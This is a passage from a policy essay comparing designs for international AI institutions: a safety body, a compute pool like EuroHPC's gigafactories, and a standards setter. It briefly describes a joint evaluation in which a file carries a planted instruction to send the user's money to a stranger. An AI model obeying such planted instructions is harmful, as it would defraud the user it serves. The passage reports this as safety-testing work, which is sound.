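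The hub could keep the method secret, but its design makes that difficult. A method is harder to protect than model weights, which are an enormous file that can be locked away. It may fit on a page, and under the rotation that CAIRNE admires at CERN, every visitor would take it home. The Centre for Future Generations wants strict security and tiered access for work with both civil and military uses, and would keep the most sensitive projects in-house under careful oversight. Zhang and colleagues would write research-security rules into the founding agreement. Such measures might work for a small permanent staff, but they would remove much of what made the laboratory a hub, and seven governments would each want to learn of the method before the others.

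A milder option is to delay publication. The hub could warn trusted developers and security agencies, then publish six months later. This would give them some time to prepare, provided nobody else found the method in the meantime, but it would also give the members' companies a head start, which outsiders would notice.

A hub might do better to decide before the discovery, through its choice of topics. It could publish everything it does and avoid research whose publication it would regret, such as work aimed directly at making general-purpose models cheaper to train. CERN's founders did something similar when they took accelerators and left reactors to the national programmes. The line is harder to draw in AI, where a study of why models learn can show how to make them learn faster, and no list of topics will exclude every unexpected result. EFAI already includes learning methods among its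 aims, so it cannot rely on avoiding such research, and its founders will need a publication rule for this case before the laboratory opens.

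## The safety body: shared safety research and testing

The purpose of a safety body would be to find out how AI models can do harm and how to prevent it, so it would deliberately look for the kind of dangerous discovery that a research hub might make by accident. Proposals for such a body usually give it three jobs: research into making AI safe, testing models for dangerous abilities, and advising governments on the evidence. These jobs need different staff, different amounts of compute and very different degrees of cooperation from the companies that build the models.

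### Research, testing and advice

Safety research looks for ways to make models reliable and hard to misuse. Some of it concerns training, for example how to teach a model to refuse a would-be poisoner without also refusing a chemistry student. Another branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Safety research requires people who could get jobs building frontier models, and a good deal of compute for them to train and alter models of their own. Interpretability also requires access to the weights. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that it may not require the weights of the latest models, which companies guard most closely. A body that did only research could probably do much of its work with open-weight models.

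Testing, or evaluation, measures what a particular model can do. A test team needs specialists in the relevant danger, such as biologists or professional hackers. It also needs engineers who are good at *elicitation*, getting a model to perform at its best, because a clumsy tester will miss abilities that a determined criminal would find. Testing uses far less compute than training, but it requires access to the company's newest model, preferably before release. Ho and colleagues think testers can work effectively through an API, the interface through which software sends questions to a model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a more demanding standard. Under it, testers must at least be able to question the model without restriction, and ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough time and compute to explore, and the freedom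 to decide how to present the results.

Companies worry that testers will copy their models. Testers also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that can read them can train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect testers' secrets poorly.

Advising governments requires much less, because a panel of scientists can read the published research and write a report without chips or any company's permission. Ho and colleagues assign this work to a separate institution, a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They doubt it would have enough research to review, since the climate panel's latest assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers and research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. A version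 of the commission now exists anyway in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversees. More than 100 experts wrote its second edition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project to do the research, on the scale of CERN or ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor. The world's best researchers would work there on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. They would have large computing resources, the project's own engineers and access to advanced models under agreements with the leading developers. Because much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits, the project would not have to be purely intergovernmental like CERN. Governments that already took the risks seriously would start it with the companies, and membership would widen later so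 that developers elsewhere would recognise the findings. Safety findings would be public. Members could own other valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give states a selfish reason to join.

The case for the project is that safety research would go faster with more money, more compute and better coordination. An institution with CERN's prestige might also attract good scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

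Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one, Brundage, worked at OpenAI, so their two doubts about what companies would accept deserve attention. First, the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, leaving those companies with less expertise and the researchers with a poorer understanding of the systems they are trying to make safe. Second, companies might refuse to share their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers or work out how the developer built it.

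Ho and colleagues suggest a remedy for each, but the remedies work against each other. One is to let company researchers hold a second post at the project, which keeps expertise in the companies but also creates a group of people who carry secrets between the companies and the project. To reassure companies about their models, Ho and colleagues would also restrict membership, divide information into compartments and control how researchers use each model. These measures make the project less like the broad, open collaboration that was supposed to give its findings authority. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the project would be the best way to do the research.

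Chatham House has a longer list of what such a body would need: its own data centres, secure funding, staff to manage relations with companies and governments, and access to both companies' models and the data used to train them. It could then compare the safety of rival companies' models side by side, which no company can do. The essay also acknowledges more openly that such a body would depend on others. A body that does not build the most capable systems will always learn about them late and from someone else, which makes it a less exciting place to work and leaves it open to capture by the companies it studies. Some harms also appear only when a hospital or an employer uses a model, so a laboratory may never see them.

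### A climate panel instead of a laboratory

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, starts from what regulators need to know. He describes a cycle in which researchers identify risks, regulators write rules in response to the findings, and researchers then test what remains uncertain. His model is car safety in the United States, where insurers paid for crash tests because safer cars meant fewer claims, and regulators then used the results. Fewer than ten engineers and scientists at the insurers' institute design and run its tests on new cars.

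Frazier argues that only an international body would have the money, expertise and independence to do this safety research and testing for AI. National plans tend to serve national goals. The proposed American research cloud, for example, was meant to keep the United States ahead, and would have served only users with American ties.

Even so, Frazier thinks a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. CERN's founders were neighbours with similar aims, and several later closed their own physics laboratories and sent the staff and money to Geneva. Governments that regard AI as a source of military and commercial power will not do the same with their AI laboratories. A body modelled on the IPCC looks more feasible, because it would require much less from governments. The IPCC's experts assess existing research at intervals, and governments comment on the drafts and approve the outcome. The panel is also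 cheap. The $2 million that the United States withdrew in 2017 was nearly half of the panel's annual operating money, so it ran on a little over $4 million a year, well under 1% of CERN's budget.

Frazier regards that budget as a warning. An AI panel could not rely on volunteers, who have better-paid uses for their time, and it could not take the six or seven years that the IPCC usually needs between assessments. A bigger difficulty is that the example of car crash tests supports a testing laboratory, while the panel that Frazier finds feasible would, like the IPCC, summarise other people's work and take no measurements itself. If companies run most of the tests, the panel will mostly be summarising results that companies have produced about their own systems.

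### Is safety knowledge a public good?

Ho and colleagues suggest that safety research may be underfunded because it is a public good. Chatham House's examples of what companies may undersupply include robustness tests, tools for auditors and data sets for detecting bias. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) compares AI to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information because a crash is bad for both.

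This is true of some safety knowledge, but companies also pay for a lot of safety research because it improves their products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the technique improves performance as well as safety. Companies don't need a treaty to do more of this research, so a public body would add most by doing the work they have little commercial reason to fund, much as a research hub would.

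Publishing a test can destroy its value. Developers gather training data from the internet, so later models tend to be trained on published questions and answers, and a high score then means only that the model has seen the questions. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators hold back some of their questions, but explains that this would greatly reduce the problem only if they held back a large share. It suggests that impartial outside bodies keep the questions. This is a good argument for an international institution, but the institution would have to keep its tests secret, which is not what people usually mean by a public good.

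### Can rivals share it without strengthening each other?

During the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues use the episode to show that rivals can share safety technology. They explain that this was possible because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. It is unclear how much AI safety knowledge can be shared without revealing other knowledge about AI, and this is the weakest part of the case for a shared safety body.

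Joint safety research could carry four risks. It might advance AI capabilities in general. It might help a rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, for example when researchers testing whether a model could attack a power grid have to describe the grid's weak points. And it might give a partner the chance to do damage, perhaps by hiding a back door in shared software.

A government that shares its best methods for finding dangerous abilities in AI models may also be sharing methods for producing them. Testers use elicitation techniques to discover the most that a model can do, but anyone else can use them to get more out of a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built this technique into some of their systems.

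Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of cooperation against these risks. They find it relatively easy for rivals to cooperate on research into verifying claims about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it, and on common protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They consider shared infrastructure and shared evaluations harder but do not advise rivals to avoid them, and they think tests for false or biased output would usually be harmless.

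This result is awkward for a safety body, because the purpose of a safety laboratory would be to share machines and testing, while verification and protocols are largely the work of a standards setter.

The Singapore Consensus looks at first like evidence that the problem is manageable. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all in a personal capacity. The participants agreed on a list of research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The document also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain from sharing results even with competitors. These include certain verification methods, risk-management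 standards and risk evaluations. Its first example is carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk.

But Tegmark and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues for these areas, and several people contributed to both documents, so the two are hardly separate evidence. They also differ in emphasis, since Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder things to share. The conference produced agreement on questions, which requires a government to give up much less than sharing answers would.

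Scientists in rival countries already share a great deal without an institution. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. Their governments cooperate far less. Since published science already crosses the border, a safety body that included both countries would add something mainly by sharing what scientists do not publish, which is where the risks are greatest. A body made up of allies would have an easier time but would leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

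### The network of national institutes

Governments have so far built something looser than any of these proposals. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each has a national institute or government office that studies and tests AI. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, interpreting results and involving more countries.

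Its purpose has since narrowed. In December 2025, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the body had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", and the members now concentrate on how to measure AI well.

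They have published three joint tests. In the first, in 2024, they tested the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. Jackson reports that small differences in method could affect the results. Two countries' scores may therefore not be directly comparable.

The third test concerned agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. The British institute led the strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For the Singapore strand, the members assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages, from French to Telugu. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to do something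 harmless, such as read a file, and the file contains a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores the planted instruction, and fails if it obeys it or refuses the user's original request. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

Singapore ran two models through the tasks, and France and South Korea tried variations. Two other models then graded the results, up from one in the second joint test, and people who knew the languages checked the grades. The members found so few public tests for agents that they had to rewrite some meant for chatbots, changing questions about how to do something harmful into orders to do it. Translating software tools was harder than translating the tasks, because someone had to decide which parts of the code a Korean or Kenyan programmer would write in the local language.

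Seah and colleagues stress that they were more interested in improving methods than in how the models scored. They refer to the models by letter when describing the Singapore strand, so a government could not use that description to decide which product to avoid. The nine participants they list do not include the United States, which is still a member.

By late 2026 the network was active but modest. Members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance on best practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the guidance helps outside testers choose suitable tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The network plans to address agents next.

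The network cannot do most of what Ho and colleagues or Chatham House wanted. Its joint tests run on the members' own systems, and it has no laboratory where their researchers work side by side. China is not a member, and the network cannot require a company to provide a model. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) mentions the British institute's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes a memorandum with the Canadian company Cohere. Each of these arrangements is between one institute and one company and gives the other nine members no access. The power to inspect companies or stop a release would require a kind of standards setter that does not yet exist.

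### Would governments trust an international body more?

Supporters say that people would believe test results from an international laboratory but not from a company testing its own product or a state testing its own national champion. Chatham House adds that a treaty could give the laboratory immunities and a council of many states, which would protect it from pressure by any one state.

Recent experience is less clear. In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters reported that Liz Kendall, the British technology minister, said many countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work. Although a minister can be expected to say this, her statement suggests that a single country's institute can get other countries to listen if it is competent and has access to the models.

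International membership does not make states impartial either. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says that the US institute will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In its coverage of a meeting in Ottawa about the International AI Safety Report, BetaKit reported that some experts and policymakers privately feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The history of the IPCC also suggests that independence does not always create trust. Frazier recounts that American officials were reluctant to leave climate assessments to an organisation composed mainly of scientists. This is partly why governments have such a large role in the panel, and having some control over it made them trust it more.

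The best evidence for an international laboratory comes from the network's own tests. Adan and colleagues reviewed the documented role of every member institute in all three tests and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya progressed from checking answers to writing ten fraud tasks and their tools, and its staff are named as co-authors. But there is no record that Kenya ever ran a model, so it is unclear whether it could have repeated the tests. Most members must therefore trust the results of the few that have the computers and access needed to run the models. A laboratory with its own computers, open to staff from every member, would partly solve this problem, which a network of national institutes probably cannot do.

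### A dangerous ability in an unreleased model

Suppose the body tests a model that a company in one member state plans to release in two months. It finds that the model can break into the control systems of water utilities, which no earlier model could do. Whom may the body tell?

The safety body should tell the company everything immediately, since only the company can change the model or delay it. Whether to tell the other members is a harder question. Water utilities in every member state are at risk, and every member has paid for the test. But each government that learns the details is another possible source of leaks, and some have intelligence agencies that would like the ability themselves.

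Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the network. Thurnherr considers some information safe to share by default, such as evaluation standards and lessons about running an institute. Test results from before a model's release are classed as "high trust" information until the release, along with model weights. Thurnherr would not give them to the network by default, though an institute might share them with a trusted ally. One reason is that companies might stop cooperating if their secrets got out, and the institute would then lose its access wherever no law requires companies to share. Another is that a leaked result can show competitors and criminals which abilities are worth pursuing. After the release, the institute has to decide case by case whether to share the results.

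Canada's institute allows somewhat wider sharing. It treats the public, trusted bodies and the developer as separate recipients, and it names the network's members among those who might receive sensitive findings, such as methods for getting round a model's safeguards, over secure channels. In practice governments seem to prefer to share with fewer countries. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026) describes an October agreement that the two countries will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four of the network's ten members belong to it. Water utilities in the other six (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU) would presumably hear of such findings later, if at all.

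National institutes can choose whom to confide in like this, but an international body would find it hard to justify telling four of its members and not the other six. Companies would stop submitting unreleased models if it told every member everything, but members would question why they were funding it if it told them nothing.

The most workable answer is probably to share the warning more widely than the method. The company would get the full findings. All the member governments would get a short notice at the same time, explaining which kind of system is exposed, how serious the danger is and what to repair. The notice would leave out the company's name and the technique. The public would get the result on release or after a fixed period, whichever came first. Members would soon guess the name, because there are so few frontier developers, and knowing that an attack is possible helps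 an attacker, but the arrangement would still give Kenya's engineers the same two months as Britain's.

The company would have to accept these terms before the test, because afterwards it would have every reason to refuse. The Paris Call, which several governments and AI companies backed in November 2026, does not settle these terms. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), it provides for independent assessments and a public directory of non-sensitive results, but the French presidency's statement set no timetable or penalties. If the company released the model anyway, the safety body could only warn people.

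## The compute pool: shared access to machines and models

In the joint tests run by the national safety institutes, Kenya's staff wrote tasks but apparently never ran a model themselves. Many universities, small companies and governments similarly have people with ideas but no machines to try them on. A compute pool addresses this shortage by having its members pay for large computers together and divide up the time. The members do not have to agree on a research programme.

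### How a pool works

The biggest working example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists 12 machines so far, including JUPITER in Germany and Alice Recoque in France. It also lists 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use AI, and 13 smaller "antennas".

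According to PRACE, an association of European supercomputing centres, existing centres house and operate the machines, while EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of computing time. That share is between 35% and 50%, depending on the machine. The rest belongs to the host country and its partners, which gives governments a good reason to want to host a machine.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three ways for companies to apply for time at the AI factories. Beginners use "Playground" access, which lets them try the technology within two working days. The next step up, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, offers up to 50,000 processor-hours over at most three months, with approval in four working days. This equals about 23 processors running continuously for three months, which is enough to adapt an existing model to Estonian medical records but far too little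 to build a large one from scratch. Anyone who needs more applies for "Large Scale" access, which lasts up to a year and involves a proper evaluation.

The operator of a shared computer always knows who is using it, for how long and on how many processors. Whether the operator can also read the users' data depends on the technical design and the contract. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the EU's requirements for its next generation of machines. Users must be able to count on exclusive control of their data and models, and the operator must keep the facility's own records inside the EU and out of reach of foreign courts. A public oversight body will monitor what types of user are on the machines. A government could therefore learn that a drug company is training a large model without learning what the model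 is. The drug company wants this privacy, but it also makes it hard for anyone at the pool to check whether users are doing what they said they would do.

### Chips and colliders

CERN's Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and CERN plans to run it until about 2041. One of the older accelerators that feed it, the Proton Synchrotron, has been working since 1959. Physicists keep improving these machines, but the tunnels and much of the equipment last for decades.

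AI chips become outdated much sooner than a collider does. EuroHPC JU treats five years as the typical period over which an owner writes off a supercomputer, so a pool would go through six or seven generations of chips during the life of one collider. Old chips still work, but they use more electricity for each calculation than new ones, and competitors will be using newer chips. Buying chips early and storing them does not help. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses a government reserve that would buy advanced chips and release them slowly, and warns that the chips would lose value in storage.

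A pool therefore needs steady income more than a large founding gift, and it cannot spend five years on diplomacy, as CERN did. It might also do better to buy computing time than hardware. In the EU's new scheme, private consortia will own the machines and bear the risk that they become outdated quickly. Public authorities will pay for computing hours over five years, and the price per standard unit of performance in later contracts may not exceed that in the original bid.

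### A hundredth of a cluster

A pool can divide its machines among many users, but a hundred small shares are not worth the same as one large share. The round numbers in the following example are only illustrative.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. The cluster then performs 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is very large though probably not a record in late 2026, takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

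A training run that takes 29 days on the whole cluster would take nearly eight years on one hundredth of it. By then the chips would be past their write-off date and the model would be obsolete. The pool could instead lend the whole cluster to a hundred projects in turn. Each would finish its run in 29 days, but the last would have to wait nearly eight years to begin.

Small jobs can share a machine much more easily than large ones. The 29-day run uses about 69 million processor-hours, more than two thirds of what the European Future AI Initiative hopes to have in a year. The same hours would give some 1,400 companies a full Fast Lane allocation each. A pool must therefore choose between many small users and a few frontier runs. A committee of paying members will probably favor the small users, because they can be spread across every member state.

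National pools make the same choice. UKRI, the British research funding agency, has offered up to 8 million hours on the supercomputer Isambard-AI, in allocations of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours. Even the full 8 million would cover only about a ninth of the run in the example.

### The gigafactories

The EU hopes to avoid the choice by building much bigger machines. It announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the bidding in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments will contribute as much as €10 billion for up to seven sites and expect at least €20 billion from private investors. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly.

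The tender measures size in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, although bidders are supposed to install the newest chips available. By this measure JUPITER, the most powerful AI factory, has about 24,000. These are the minimum sizes and the EU's contributions for each site:

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
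| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Chips in the second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's money. The EU's contributions to the first phase total €1 billion, the amount that Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports as committed. The states' contributions bring the first phase to €2 billion. The other €8 billion of planned public support depends on an EU budget that governments have yet to settle. According to e15's Czech report *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, the Commission first planned €20 billion of public support and then halved it.

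A gigafactory is an unusual pool because its members will not own it. EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU will pay no more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the consortium will sell the computing hours that public authorities do not buy. Governments will be large, reliable customers with some say over who else gets in and over changes of ownership.

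This arrangement saves public money but weakens the claim to independence. A company or public body under European control must lead each consortium, but foreign cloud companies may rent part of a site and sell services from it. Those services may be exempt from most of the sovereignty rules, though not from the screening of users. The chips will also be foreign. After a trade deal with the United States, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Bidders may propose European chips for later.

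The bigger machine also doesn't fully remove the choice between small users and frontier runs. The tender asks operators to provide a single undivided block of chips for very large training runs, but only "on a best-efforts basis". A site with 40,000 chips would need about 72 days for the run in the example. No other customer could use the site during that time, and those paying for most of the building may object.

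The timetable has slipped repeatedly. Officials had expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025. When they opened the bidding in July 2026, they set a deadline of 12 November, and in October they moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived by then, which is not unusual, since companies rarely submit a multi-billion-euro bid three weeks early. In November the deadline for medium sites moved again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU explained that some governments had not finished their budget procedures. The same notice left the deadline for large sites at 3 December, but on 30 November El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that it had been extended to 30 December.

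Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay very regrettable but told reporters that projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Operators then have up to 18 months to open. If everything goes well, the first machines should be running by about the end of 2028, nearly four years after the announcement. The full 100,000 chips would come later. The American company xAI had a cluster of about that size in 2024.

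### One winner: the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In the meantime, the EU has tried to train a frontier model on the machines it already has. In February, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition whose single winner would receive up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. The winner would use it to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the model's weights). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open-source, cover all 24 official EU languages and perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities".

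The second promise is hard to believe. Even on the generous assumption that all of EuroHPC's machines together equal the 100,000 chips in the example, EUROPA would have the use of 2,500 chips for a year. That is about 22 million processor-hours, fewer than Meta reported for a single model in mid-2024. It would yield about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the total for the run in the example. EuroHPC encouraged applicants to use a design called mixture-of-experts, which gets more out of each processor-hour because only part of the model is used for any given word, but the leading companies can use efficient designs too.

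EUROPA could still be well worth the electricity it uses. Companies have little commercial reason to make a model that is very good at Maltese or Irish, and a public administration in Valletta may care more about that than about international rankings. The prize is also large for a compute pool. An earlier EU contest offered winners 2 million hours each on the Leonardo machine, according to a 2024 description by Cineca, the Italian supercomputing centre that runs it. But the EU called EUROPA a frontier project and gave it only a fortieth of the capacity, presumably because the other users would not have accepted much more.

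### Switzerland's network

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is smaller and is meant to serve different people. The Swiss foreign ministry launched it at Davos in January 2024 with the federal technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne. Its other partners include ELLIS and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects African researchers.

EuroHPC mainly serves the countries that fund it, while ICAIN aims to bring computing time, data and expertise to people who have not paid for them, especially researchers in poorer countries. ICAIN uses existing supercomputers, such as Alps in Lugano, so it can start small without waiting for a new facility. But its size depends on how many hours the owners of those machines are willing to lend, and they already have their own users waiting. A network like this is a good way to find out which projects deserve more computing power,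 but it could not give any of them enough to train a frontier model.

### Sharing the model instead of the machine

A frontier run might make more sense if everybody could use the result. Two of the versions that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes differ in roughly this way. The "CERN for AI for Good" would divide its machines among many projects, while the "CERN for Frontier AI" would spend most of its computing time on one general model and then have to decide how to share it.

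The paper offers three ways to share the model. The project could offer structured access to customers in all the participating countries. It could send a copy of the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs. Or it could publish the weights later, once better models existed and the risk seemed low. The second option is the most attractive to a government that wants some control, but it is also the hardest to secure, because a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded copy.

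Ho and colleagues would go further and share finished models without necessarily building any. Their "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies, could buy access to models from existing developers or pay them to build suitable ones. They compare it to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. The case for it is that companies may neglect some languages and places, charge more than poorer users can afford, and protect their secrets by restricting access so tightly that useful applications never get built.

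For a health ministry in a poor country, shared access to a model has advantages over an allotment of processor-hours, because the ministry does not need to train anything and each answer costs little. But the ministry also learns less, and it depends on a supplier that could change the model or the price. A pool of machines lets local researchers make something of their own.

The EU is in effect buying access to both machines and models. Its gigafactory tender divides services into three layers: managed access to the chips, a ready-made environment for developing models, and finished models that a small firm or a town hall can use without AI specialists. Finished models and similar services will initially make up half of the public purchase at the medium sites and 40% at the large ones.

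### Does access change much?

Ho and colleagues raise the most serious doubt about their own proposal. They write that the obstacles that keep poorer societies from benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". To use a model, a hospital needs usable records, reliable electricity, people who can fit the model into its daily work, and someone to call when it breaks. Ho and colleagues are unsure whether the Collaborative would do more good than other kinds of development aid.

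The objection is stronger for machines. A data centre needs a great deal of power, water and specialised knowledge, so reserving chips for poorer countries would often leave them with equipment they cannot run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting aside part of the capacity of existing data centres for them at a subsidised price. They would then not have to run the equipment themselves, but they would still be short of engineers.

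Pools have started to respond by offering help along with computing time. Each Fast Lane project gets expert support, and the EU states in its gigafactory tender that it does not want to buy chips alone. I think most people who have taught programming would also reply that engineers learn by using machines, so a country that waits for engineers before it provides machines will wait a long time.

It is unclear how much demand there is. Virkkunen often points out that the Commission expected four or five expressions of interest in the gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations. But these came from people who wanted to build and host subsidised data centres, which is different from wanting to use them. Better evidence would be how many of the computing hours EuroHPC allots go unused, and what users produce with the rest.

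### Does a pool spread dangerous abilities?

If access does make a difference, it also helps people with bad intentions. Ho and colleagues see no easy way round this, because the Collaborative has to give many people access to powerful AI to succeed, and a general-purpose model that helps a vaccine laboratory may also help someone make a weapon.

Sharing machines is safer than sharing model weights in one respect, because an operator can cut off a user mid-job but nobody can recall copied weights. Once users take away their finished models, however, the operator has no control over how those models are used. Under structured access, the owner can keep refusing dangerous requests, although this protection weakens if outsiders manage to imitate the model.

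Defenders of pools can add that anyone with money can already rent chips from a commercial cloud, so a pool adds most to what people without money can do. A publicly run pool may also check its users more carefully than a company that sells computing time. Small allocations can't produce a frontier model, but some narrow models, in biology for example, could be dangerous without needing much computing power. Reviewers should therefore probably worry more about a project's subject than its size.

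Ho and colleagues' own remedy is to deny membership to states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or to admit only those that accept common rules. This may well be necessary, but it screens by country, and individual applicants do not always fit the judgment made about their country.

### An applicant from a country under export controls

Suppose a hydrologist at a public university applies for 200,000 processor-hours to train a model that forecasts floods. The reviewers rank the application first, but the United States and several of the pool's members restrict sales of advanced chips to the country where the university is located.

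Under EuroHPC's present rules, this university could not apply to the call for scientific projects at the AI factories. As EuroHPC JU describes it, the call is open to applicants established in a member state or in a country associated with the EU's research programme, and the university is in neither. If the same hydrologist worked in Bologna, the university there could apply. The gigafactories will be open to users worldwide, so their operators must screen every request, including those made through a cloud company renting part of the site. If a foreign user might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests, the public oversight body must approve the agreement first.

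The body would have good reasons to refuse access to a state under export controls. Those controls are meant to limit the state's computing power, and lending it chips over the internet would defeat that purpose. The same processors can run a weapons simulation or a flood forecast, and the pool has promised not to inspect its users' work. American suppliers might also refuse to sell the pool the next generation of chips unless it restricts its users.

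There are also good reasons to say yes. Using 200,000 hours over a year would occupy only about 23 processors. Floods kill people who have no influence over their government's weapons programme. CERN, which is often cited in this debate, has cooperation agreements with both China and Iran.

As a reasonable compromise, a university in a member state could hold the allocation and run the training itself. The hydrologist would supply the code and the data, both open to inspection, and everyone would get the finished forecasts. This treats the applicant worse than other users, who keep their work private, and it needs a partner willing to take responsibility. It would not help with a project whose result was itself dangerous, such as a model for designing toxins, but the pool should reject such a project from any applicant.

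Whatever the body decides about the hours, it will have little control over EUROPA's model, the best-known product of Europe's pool, because the model will be openly available. The hydrologist's government will be able to download it the same day as everyone else.

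## The standards setter: agreed tests, limits and inspection

EUROPA's developers may publish their model because no international rule requires them to keep dangerous weights private or defines which weights are dangerous. A standards setter would write such rules. Lawyers could do much of this work in meetings, and whether the standards setter also needs a laboratory depends on the kind of standard it sets.

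### Three kinds of standard

A *measurement standard* specifies how to test something so that two competent laboratories get the same answer. For an AI model, it might fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the software tools the model may use and the scoring method. Developing such a standard takes laboratory work, because small differences in method can affect a score, as the national safety institutes learned from running joint tests. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures is a precedent for an international laboratory of this kind, and is much older than CERN. Seventeen states founded it by treaty in 1875, and its scientists still compare countries' measurements in laboratories outside Paris.

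A *conduct standard* describes what developers should do, such as testing a model before release, guarding its weights or reporting serious incidents. Committees usually write these standards based on industry experience. The committees need expertise and patience, but they can use other people's test results.

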